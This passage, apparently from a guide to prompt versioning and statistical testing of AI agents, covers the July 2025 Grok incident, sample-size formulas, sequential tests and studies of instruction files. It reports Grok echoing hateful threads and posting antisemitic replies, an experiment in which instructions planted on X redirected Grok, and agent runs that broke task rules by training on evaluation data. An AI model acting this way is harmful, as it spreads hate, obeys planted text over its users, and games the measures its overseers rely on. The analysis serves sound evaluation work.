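Git would show that the prompt on day 10 is identical to the one on day 1. Yet the agent might still approve some refunds without a lookup, because its notes describe cases where it did so. It may fill in "notify", as it did before, and then tell customers to expect an email that never arrives. It will also approve refunds on orders from three weeks ago, since the restored line still allows refunds for 30 days.

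The shop has never run this combination. It has seen version 1 with the old components and version 2 with the new ones, and neither result reveals how version 1 does with the new ones. Suppose that the agent handled 95% of cases correctly with version 1 on day 1, that version 2 scored 93% in a test on day 2, and that by day 9 its score had fallen to 90%. If the text and the other components affected the score independently, the shop could estimate the result of the rollback by adding back the two points that version 2 cost:

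90% + (95% − 93%) = 92%

The guidance from Anthropic and OpenAI gives reason to doubt that the effects are independent. A line that helped the older snapshot may hinder the newer one. The true figure could then be below 90%, and if so the rollback would make matters worse. The shop can find out by testing version 1 with the day-9 model, tools, harness and notes before it restores the text. If it had stored all of these in one bundle with the prompt, it could have restored more of them together, though not the refund period or the money.

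## How did discarded instructions and their effects return in Grok?

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began receiving instructions that xAI had stopped using. A change to code outside the prompt had put them back into the live prompt, but the published version did not contain them. Teams that restore an old prompt usually assume they can read everything their agent receives, which was not true here. A week later, xAI reported that a newer Grok model had found something on the web that resulted from the failure and had repeated it.

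Grok answers questions in its own apps. It also runs as a bot, @grok, which replies in public when users of the social network X mention it in a post.

### Who could change the prompt?

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after two edits that it disowned. In February 2025, users found that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. As Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who thought the change would help, and xAI reverted it.

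At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, somebody edited Grok's prompt to make the bot give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI called the edit unauthorised. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), the company said the edit had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes, but did not say who had made it.

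xAI restored the previous prompt and promised stricter reviews and a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It also promised to publish all its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports. These measures limit who may edit the prompt, but a reviewer of prompt edits will not necessarily see a change to the code that assembles it.

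The Decoder also found that the February revert had not fully restored Grok's earlier answers. Its answers about Musk and Trump remained more guarded, and in April it no longer named them as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected hidden controls such as further training. An ordinary model update or different search results could have had the same effect, and xAI has not published enough to determine the cause.

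### Sixteen hours in July

The table gives the main events of July 2025 in Pacific time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| 6 or 7 July | xAI adds a line on "politically incorrect" claims to the published prompt |
| 7 July, about 11 PM | A code change adds the old instructions to the bot's live prompt |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices the bot's replies and starts to investigate |
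| 8 July, about 3:13 PM | xAI disables the bot on X |
| 8 July, late | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt |
| 9 July, late | xAI releases Grok 4 |
| 11 July, late | xAI publishes its explanation |
| 15 July | xAI announces changes to Grok 4's prompt |

On 8 July, Grok replied to an account using the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok wrote that people with such surnames, "often Jewish", kept appearing in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

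### Instructions outside the published file

In its statement of 11 July, xAI traced the posts to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning code that runs before the bot's model receives its input. The update triggered an "unintended action" that appended deprecated instructions, which should no longer be used but have not been removed, to the prompt. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours, which matches the time between the code change and the suspension.

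The live prompt therefore came from at least three places:

live prompt = system prompt file + text appended by other code + posts from the thread on X

Publishing or reviewing the first part does not show whether the second has changed. The file itself may also be incomplete, because xAI publishes its prompts as templates, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the public repository. A template can contain gaps that a program fills and conditions that it checks when it builds the prompt.

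The same thing could happen to the refund agent. Suppose the shop used the line "Approve simple refunds without a lookup" during a holiday rush, then switched it off but left it in the harness. A programmer reorganising the harness could accidentally switch it back on. Git would show no edit to the prompt file, and restoring an earlier version of that file would not remove the line.

If xAI's account is right, removing the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt late on 8 July would not have fixed the bot. xAI says it deleted the appended instructions, rebuilt the surrounding system and replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. It also promised to publish the bot's new prompt.

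xAI described its usual tests in some detail. Before it connects a new model to the bot, it tests the model alone and then together with the bot's prompt and tools, using a range of user types found on X. It did not say whether the code change of 7 July went through any of these tests. Either the change skipped them or they missed the problem, and the two failures would need different remedies.

### How xAI identified the responsible lines

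xAI wrote that it "conducted multiple ablations and experiments" on the appended instructions. It blamed three of the eleven lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

The last two instructions appeared under the heading "Formatting", where a reviewer might not expect anything dangerous. They would probably do little harm in a friendly thread, but xAI found that in a hateful one they led Grok to follow the earlier posts when it should have refused to respond, and to reinforce any hate speech already there. Since Grok's own replies are also part of the thread, one bad reply could make the next more likely.

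The explanation is plausible, but xAI gave no results to support it. It did not report how many runs it made, how often the bot produced hateful replies with and without each line, or whether any line did harm on its own. It also quoted the phrase "follow the tone and context", which does not appear in any of the lines it listed.

### Did the published edit cause the posts?

Many observers first blamed different instructions. Before the scandal, The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025) had reported an edit to Grok's prompt. One new line instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated", and another instructed it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. After the posts appeared, NBC News pointed to both lines, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*.

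On 10 July, Willison, in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, also gave these lines as the most likely cause. Two days later, Willison added that xAI had blamed different lines, including one that had never been in the public repository. Readers could find a convincing explanation in the published prompt, but they could not have told from it that other instructions were involved.

The published edit probably affected Grok's answers in some way. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests in which the answers moved to the right after the edit. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved them further right on more than half of the questions, though not on social topics such as abortion. But these shifts on political questions were far less extreme than praising Hitler.

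The Fortune report *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) is weaker evidence. It quotes a programmer who attributed the change in Grok's replies to the published edit, but it appeared nearly nine hours after the deprecated instructions had returned, so those instructions may have influenced some of the replies users were complaining about.

The timing gives xAI's account some support, because the posts about Hitler date from 8 July, after the code change. However, the Daily Dot mentioned strange replies from as early as 5 July, before either set of lines is known to have been in use. It did not establish that these replies had the same cause as the later posts.

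The main difficulty is that the published edit and the deprecated instructions were presumably both in force from 11 PM on 7 July until the suspension. The edit had been in use without the deprecated instructions for a day or two at most, and there is no public record of the bot running with those instructions but without the edit. As with Anthropic's word limit, finding out whether either one alone was enough to cause the behaviour, or whether the two interacted, would require testing all four combinations. xAI has not said whether its ablations covered the published edit.

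The "politically incorrect" line later returned in a modified form. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the new prompt again encouraged such claims but now required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". By then xAI had also changed the model and other instructions, so comparing the bot's behaviour before and after does not isolate the effect of that line.

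xAI's statement is also the only evidence outsiders have that the deprecated instructions were in the live prompt. The list describes Grok as "extremely skeptical", a phrase that also appears in the first published version of the prompt, according to The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025). The match makes it more credible that xAI was quoting real earlier text, but it does not show what the model received on 8 July.

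Copying the tone of a thread cannot explain every bad reply. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that Grok made some of the Nazi references unprompted, and the Steinberg post, as Czopek describes it, was cruel but not antisemitic. The line about offending people might explain these cases.

The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected to blaming any prompt. He argued that nobody can push other companies' models into Nazism with a small change to a system prompt, so xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety. No one has published a test of the same instructions on several models, but his objection is fair. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", yet a prompt only has an effect through a model. Removing the lines may have been enough to stop the posts while leaving a model that similar lines could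 push the same way.

### How the episode came back through search

On 15 July xAI announced that it had found two more problems, this time in Grok 4. According to the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet when a user asked for one. The search found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", which affected its answers.

The model in the July incident was probably Grok 3, as Willison and Czopek report. But Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, suspected that xAI had quietly started using Grok 4, and xAI's explanation does not name the model. If it was Grok 3, the name passed to a new model without any shared conversation or saved notes. The bot had published the name, people had copied it, and a search tool returned it to the new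 model as a fact about Grok.

Restoring Grok's earlier instructions cannot remove the record of what it posted. X no longer shows many of the posts, but screenshots and news reports remain. Most of these belong to other people, and deleting them all would be impossible.

Posts on X were already known to be able to influence Grok's answers. In February 2025, Willison described an experiment by Fabian Stelzer, who posted disguised instructions on X with an invented keyword. When a user later included the keyword in a question, Grok 3 found the post and replied with a haiku, as the post had instructed. Stelzer did this deliberately, but the "MechaHitler" meme could affect Grok even if the people sharing it did not intend that.

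xAI responded with more prompt text. For questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, the new lines warned that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". They told the model to rely on the identity it already knew and to avoid searching in these cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because a user could still get the old result by requesting a search.

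The restriction on searches covers Grok's behaviour as well as its name, so a user who asks what the bot did on 8 July may get an answer from the model's own knowledge, without the news reports that could correct it. A future model could also learn the meme in training, and an instruction not to search would not remove it. Czopek quotes an expert who says that xAI trained Grok partly on X posts, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists publicly available data among the training material for a later model.

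The other problem announced on 15 July also involved search. When users asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the topic. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) points out that no line in the published prompt told it to do this. xAI added a line requiring answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Two days earlier, xAI had written in the prompt file that it was also working on a fix to the model, so it evidently did not think changing the prompt was enough.

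### Has the public repository matched the live prompts?

By xAI's own account, its public prompt repository did not match the instructions Grok was running in July 2025. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that the line about offending people was missing from the repository's whole history. He understood that xAI copied prompts there by hand, and recommended a system that would update the repository whenever a new prompt went live. Such a system would still have missed the deprecated instructions if it had published only the template and not the assembled text.

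Outside observers had trouble following even the published changes. The Verge's *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* reported that xAI had briefly removed the "politically incorrect" line and then put it back. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* said the 15 July update removed it. The accounts may differ partly because Grok 3 and Grok 4 had different prompts. The Decoder found that xAI had removed the line from Grok 3's prompt but not from Grok 4's.

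The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing its system prompts. It listed separate prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as text that xAI inserts before developers' own prompts. The institute did not test whether the published text matched what the models received.

xAI then seems to have stopped updating the repository. In January 2026, Belanger's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* reported that xAI had last changed its public safety instructions two months earlier. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's page listed the repository's last change as about six months old. xAI's model card for Grok 4.20, a model used in its apps and on X, is dated 7 April 2026. Unless xAI ran the new model on prompts from the previous autumn, the repository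 was out of date by then. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products.

xAI did publish the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, in July 2026. But Willison found only a single commit, so readers could not see how the code had changed before its release.

Asking Grok for its prompt is not a reliable check either. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, received a message that the model could not show its system prompt, though the message may have been a display fault. When another user obtained what looked like the prompt, Willison pointed out that the model might have searched the web and found the published prompt of ordinary Grok 4.

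## How many runs does it take to tell a real change from chance?

xAI and Anthropic each blamed particular lines after running ablations, but neither has said how many runs it made. The number matters because one run before an edit and one after can't show whether the edit or chance changed the score.

### Why do identical configurations give different results?

The random choice of tokens causes much of the variation, but results also differ at temperature 0, which turns that random choice off. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. A provider's server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. According to research by Thinking Machines Lab, highlighted by Willison (2025), this is the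 main reason identical requests get different answers, since batch sizes vary with the load on the server. Tool results that change between runs, such as web search results, add further variation.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when the same test is repeated. They used SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 real software problems in which automated tests decide whether the agent's fix works. They ran each of twelve combinations of three open models, two harnesses and two temperatures ten times on the whole suite, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run falls from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

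Temperature 0 didn't make the scores more stable. For all six pairs of model and harness, the standard deviation was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the recommended setting. One model also did much worse. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. A team that lowers the temperature only for its tests is testing a different agent from the one its users get, as Jarmak also warns.

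Runs of the same problem usually diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first different token was the 5th at a temperature of 1 and the 56th at a temperature of 0. In one example at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a change to Django, a web framework. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

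An average score hides much of this inconsistency. In its better harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems per attempt. Over five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time.

### How many runs of a suite does a comparison need?

The standard formula for the number of runs per version is:

n = 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

- σ is the standard deviation of the score between identical runs.
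- δ is the smallest change that the team wants to detect.
- z_α depends on how often the team will accept a false alarm. It is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate when the team looks for changes in either direction.
- z_β depends on how often the test should detect a real change of size δ, a probability called its power. It is 0.84 for 80% power.

With these two settings, n is about 15.7 × σ²/δ². The table uses the median σ of 1.5 points from Bjarnason and colleagues.

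| Change to detect | Runs per version | Attempts at a task, both versions together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4 | 4,000 |
| 2 points | 9 | 9,000 |
| 1 point | 36 | 36,000 |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many runs. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex agent run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so detecting a 2-point change could cost between $45,000 and $135,000.

These counts assume that the team knows σ, which it usually has to estimate. If ten trial runs give an estimate of 1.5 points, the true value could plausibly be as high as 2.7, and detecting a 2-point change would then take 30 runs instead of 9. Jarmak cites a recommendation to use at least 20 trial runs for this estimate. The team also has to estimate σ from its own agent and tasks, because σ varies with both.

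Too few runs can also exaggerate an effect. With one run per version and a σ of 1.5, a difference has to reach about 4.2 points to be statistically significant. If an edit actually lowers the score by 2 points, the test will usually miss the drop, and any drop it does detect will look at least twice as large as the real one.

### What if a team runs each case only once?

Many teams have a collection of their own cases and run each of them once. If the old version succeeds with probability p₁ and the new one with probability p₂, and each gets its own random set of cases, the number of cases per version is:

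n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling 80% from 77% takes about 2,900 cases per version. With 100 cases per version, the test would reliably detect only a drop from 80% to about 62% or lower.

A real change is hard to tell from chance partly because one version may get easier cases than the other. Bjarnason and colleagues avoided this by using the same 500 problems in every run. Devstral 2, a larger coding model, solved 63.5% of them in one harness. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, compared with about 2.2 if every run had used 500 new problems.

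A paired comparison gives both versions the same cases and looks at the difference on each one. Cases that both versions pass or both fail don't affect the result. If d is the share of cases on which the outcomes differ, the number of cases is:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Suppose the new version fails 6.5% of the cases that the old one passed, and passes 3.5% that the old one failed. The success rate falls by 3 points and the outcomes differ on 10% of cases (d = 10%), so the team needs about 860 cases instead of 2,900. If the outcomes differ on 20% of cases and the success rate still falls by 3 points, the team needs about 1,740. Pairing therefore helps less with an erratic agent, because even two identical versions will often get different outcomes on the same case.

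Paired comparisons still need repeated runs. In one of Jarmak's evaluations, one configuration led another by 0.054 on five coding tasks scored from 0 to 1. The whole lead came from one task, on which it was ahead by 0.300. When Jarmak ran each task three times with each configuration, the lead on that task disappeared and the overall difference fell to 0.0035, which was not statistically significant.

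Repeating the same tasks can't show how the agent will do on others, however. Suppose a team runs N tasks k times with each version. The variance of the measured difference is then roughly:

(ω² + 2v/k) / N

Here v is the average variance between repeated attempts at one task, and ω² measures how much the true effect of the edit varies from task to task. Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding repeats reduces only the v term. An edit that helps with simple refunds but hurts with disputed ones has a large ω², so a team testing it would do better to add tasks than to repeat the ones it has.

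### What happens when a team tests many edits?

Finding the harmful line in a long prompt can take dozens of comparisons. Suppose a team removes fifty lines, one at a time, and none of them has an effect. At the 5% significance level, an average of 2.5 removals will still appear to matter. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The Holm-Bonferroni correction, which Bhardwaj includes in AgentAssay, limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. It uses each comparison's p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the edit had no effect. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

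With σ at 1.5 points, the stricter threshold of 0.05/50 raises the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point change from 9 to 20 per version. Fifty ablations and the unedited prompt would then need 1,020 runs of the suite, or 510,000 task attempts, more than eight times as many as Bjarnason and colleagues made. The team can reduce this total by testing all fifty lines with a few runs each, then retesting the lines whose removal seemed to change the score. It should judge those lines by the new runs alone, because it picked them for their extreme results in the old ones.

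A similar problem arises when a developer tries several edits and keeps the one with the highest score. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that automate this by having a model propose changes to an agent's prompts or skills and keeping those that score best. On Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, two of these programs recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers retested the same texts with eight attempts per task, the results ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2, because the programs had mostly selected lucky runs.

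### "No significant difference" is not the same as "equivalent"

A developer who shortens a prompt to save money usually hopes to show that nothing got worse. Finding no significant difference doesn't show this, because a test with few runs rarely detects a difference even when there is one.

Suppose σ is 1.5 points and the new version scores 0.5 points lower than the old one. With three runs of each, the 90% confidence interval for the true change runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 1.5. With 20 runs of each, it runs from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.3. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the larger test rules out a loss of 2 points.

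Before running an equivalence test, the team chooses the largest difference it would accept, called the margin. It declares the versions equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the comparison with 20 runs passes, but the one with three runs doesn't.

If the two versions are equally good, ten runs of each give about an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points of each other. A team that only needs to rule out a 2-point loss needs seven runs of each. But if the edit actually causes a 1-point loss, ruling out a 2-point loss takes 28 runs of each, because the true loss is closer to the 2-point limit.

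A team that hasn't planned an equivalence test can at least report the smallest change its test would have detected reliably. Jarmak recommends working this out in advance and basing it on the smallest change that would alter the team's decision.

### Why do other studies give different run counts?

Two studies from late 2026 use essentially the same formula but give answers between 5 and 181 runs. They differ mainly in what they count as a run.

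For Zeng and colleagues, a run includes the whole process of producing a new prompt or skill with one of the automatic programs, followed by a test of the result. Two runs of the same program produce different texts, so the formula needs another term:

n = 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × (τ² + σ²) / δ²

The new term, τ, is the standard deviation of true quality among texts that the same program produces. Across 171 published results, the median lead of a new program over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 5 runs of each program on a suite of spreadsheet tasks and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Confirming a lead of 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench would take 181 runs of each.

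A developer comparing two fixed prompts can leave out τ. But σ alone was typically 3.5 to 4.0 points on Terminal-Bench, and when σ is 4.0, detecting a 2-point change takes 63 runs of each prompt. Stronger models had less noisy scores mainly on suites where they already solved nearly every task.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of harness and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts late flights. Each run was one attempt, scored by the probability that the program ranked a late flight above a punctual one. The standard deviation within a typical combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst averages. When they compared two harnesses on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker harness scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

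| Study | One run | Comparison | Size of the difference, in standard deviations | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 tasks, once each | Two fixed agents, 2 points apart | 1.3 | 9 |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | One attempt at one task | A model and its larger relative | 0.9 | 21 |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | One attempt at one task | Two harnesses on the same model | 0.4–0.6 | 39–113 |

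The number of runs needed depends only on the size of the difference relative to the standard deviation. A score averaged over 500 tasks varies much less by chance than a score from one attempt. The 113 runs still take far fewer attempts, 113 with each harness compared with 4,500 for nine runs of SWE-bench Verified, but they provide evidence about only one task.

A few unusual runs can make a comparison much less sensitive. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on examples reserved for evaluation, and seven of these had the highest scores in the experiment. Including all ten raises the typical standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133, so detecting a change of the same size takes about 50% more runs.

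Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also ran the two models on consecutive days, so they could not rule out that the provider had changed something in between, although a smaller comparison on overlapping dates gave a similar result. A team can reduce this risk by alternating runs of the old and new versions instead of comparing new runs with last month's scores.

### Stopping a test early

Bhardwaj designed AgentAssay to make such tests cheaper. Its verdict is pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose a team requires a success rate of at least 85%, and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 trials. Its observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. If the agent succeeds in 180 of 200 trials, the lower end of the interval rises just above 85% and the agent passes. It would fail if the whole interval were below 85%.

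When AgentAssay compares two versions, the new one fails if its success rate is significantly lower and the observed drop is at least δ. It passes if there is no significant drop and the test had enough power to detect one of size δ. The power requirement prevents a version from passing just because the team ran too few trials. But the rule for failing is weaker than Bhardwaj claims. If the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop will be smaller than δ about half the time, so the rule can catch only about half of such drops, however many trials the team runs.

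A team can often save trials by stopping once the evidence is clear. It can't do this by repeatedly checking an ordinary test, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. With ten checks at equal intervals, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 19%. AgentAssay instead uses the sequential probability ratio test, a method developed by the statistician Abraham Wald. Suppose the team wants to know whether an agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. The test then works like this:

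1. Start with a score of 0.
2. Run one trial. If the agent succeeds, add log(0.8/0.9), which is −0.118. If it fails, add log(0.2/0.1), which is +0.693.
3. If the score is −2.25 or lower, stop and pass the agent. If it is +2.89 or higher, stop and fail it.
4. Otherwise, run another trial.

Each trial is weighted by how much more likely its outcome is at one success rate than at the other, so one failure offsets about six successes. The accepted risks set the limits, which are log(0.10/0.95) and log(0.90/0.05). An agent that never fails passes after 20 trials, and the test stops after five trials if the agent fails all of them.

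On average, the test takes about 54 trials if the true success rate is 90% or 80%, and nearly 80 if it is halfway between. A test with a fixed number of trials and the same risks of error needs about 100. Bhardwaj gives an average of 34 trials at a rate of 80%, but the formulas in the same work give 54. The test treats the 90% as known. If that figure came from a few earlier trials, the result is less certain than the stated risks suggest.

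In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing needed 22 trials where the fixed design used 100, a reduction of 78%. This is close to the best possible case, because the agents succeeded in every trial and each test stopped as soon as the rules allowed. The reduction would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails.

### Behavioural fingerprints

A pass-or-fail result discards most of what happened in a run. On an easy case, the refund agent may reach the right decision without looking up the order, and the run would still count as a success. To use more of the information, AgentAssay turns each trajectory into a behavioural fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers. These cover, among other things, how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and how much the run cost.

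AgentAssay then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions using a statistic called Hotelling's T²:

T² = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × (f₁ − f₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f₁ − f₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the average fingerprints, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, and S measures how much the 14 numbers vary and how they vary together. A difference in one of the 14 numbers counts for more if that number is normally stable. For example, if the agent almost always makes one lookup per case, a modest fall in lookups can raise an alarm after a few runs, while a similar change in the length of its answers may not.

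A fingerprint can show that behaviour has changed but not whether it has become worse. The words "without delay" should shorten the refund agent's replies, and the test would flag this intended change just as readily as it would flag a missing lookup. Someone still has to examine what changed and decide whether it matters.

Bhardwaj evaluated AgentAssay in 7,605 trials with five models, at a total cost of $227. The trials covered three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. Sequential tests with fingerprints detected a change in behaviour in 86% of comparisons, and tests based on success rates detected one in 0%. (Another passage of the same work puts the figure for fingerprints at 79%.)

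The contrast is weak evidence of how well either method finds regressions. Every agent succeeded in every trial, so there was no drop in the success rate to detect. Bhardwaj had also not yet tested versions with deliberately introduced faults, so there was no known change to check the detections against, and it is unclear how many were false alarms.

The trials were also very short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model. The trajectories that Bjarnason and colleagues collected averaged more than 400,000 tokens, which gives runs far more opportunities to diverge. The fingerprints of long runs may therefore vary much more, and a test would then need more runs to detect the same change.

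Bhardwaj also reports a saving of 100% for the complete system, which analyses stored trajectories instead of running the agent again. This method can't work for a new prompt, which has no trajectories yet. Stored runs of the old version can still save up to half the cost of a comparison, as long as the model, tools and environment have not changed since the team recorded those runs.

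## What should be measured when nobody knows what an edit will affect?

A team can run enough trials to detect a one-point change in success rate and still miss an edit's main effect. For example, the refund agent may start skipping lookups in cases where it reaches the right decision anyway.

### Behaviour can change while success stays level

Even deleting a project's whole instruction file may have no detectable effect on how many tasks an agent solves. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairings of coding agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects. The agents worked with no instruction file, with one that the project's developers had written, or with one that the agent had generated. Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4% and the generated files lowered it by 2%, but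 neither difference was significant.

The instruction files did change how the agents worked. With either kind, agents took more steps, ran more tests and read more files. The generated instruction files raised the average cost of a task by 23%. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some effects would have been hard to predict. GPT-5.1 mini ran extra commands to find and read the instruction file, although the harness had already put the file in its input.

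Each agent attempted each task only once, so the study could easily have missed a small effect on success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used fewer tasks but ran each one three times per condition, for 288 scored runs. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17.

| Project guidance | Claude Code success | Codex success |
|---|---|---|
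| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic files that the agent could open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

An equivalence test put every difference below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex. These limits are wide, since few teams would accept a 10-point loss. Khatri calls them descriptive because the study had few tasks. In a simulation of the same design, even a 30-point effect reached significance 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

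Most of Khatri's tasks either always passed or always failed, whatever guidance the agent had. A modest change in the agent is unlikely to show up on such tasks, so a test suite needs some borderline tasks, which the agent passes only sometimes. Which tasks are borderline depends on the agent. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six were borderline for only one. A team that picks tasks for their sensitivity to changes may therefore have to pick again after changing the model.

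Guidance again affected how the agent worked more clearly than it affected the result. In one project, the instruction file warned that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per task without the warning and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and the average run took 34 minutes instead of 45. Khatri found this in only five tasks, while looking through the data afterwards.

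An edit can also greatly reduce token use while success falls by an amount too small to confirm. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, told two models not to write new test files while they worked on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49.0% fewer input tokens and solved 304 problems instead of 317, a fall of 2.6 percentage points. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner used 32.9% fewer and solved 291 instead of 300, a fall of 1.8 points.

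Neither fall was statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, so a team couldn't assume that the saving didn't lower performance. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once per task and took the results for the original prompt from published runs, some of which used a different version of the harness. They don't attribute the differences to the prompt alone.

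In the same study, GPT-5.2 received the opposite instruction, to write new tests. It solved 359 problems with each prompt, but it solved 27 only with the new prompt and another 27 only with the original. Two runs with the same prompt would also differ on some problems, so it is unclear how many of these 54 changes the instruction caused. The unchanged total is still weak evidence that a particular user's task will work after the edit.

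### A check for every requirement

The most direct way to measure more is to check each requirement separately after every edit, including requirements the prompt doesn't state, as Yang and colleagues recommended.

Many checks can be ordinary programs that read the record of a run. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from BMW and Amazon Web Services in which software logs each model call, memory access and tool call, and an automated test compares the log with what should have happened. For the refund agent, a test could check that an order lookup came before every payment. Other requirements, such as telling the customer when the money will arrive, need a person or a model to read the reply.

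Some requirements apply to few cases, and a suite can look thorough while barely testing them. Suppose that 20 of 200 test cases are doubtful and that the agent passes all 20 to a human colleague. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after n cases without a failure, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent passes all 20 test cases of one kind, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for that kind is still about 14%. If it passes 100, the bound is about 3%. A team that cares about doubtful cases should therefore include many more of them in its tests than its customers send.

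A check can also be too literal. An agent that looks up the order but ignores the delivery date would pass the lookup test. A list of checks also leaves out any requirement that nobody has thought of.

### Removing lines one at a time

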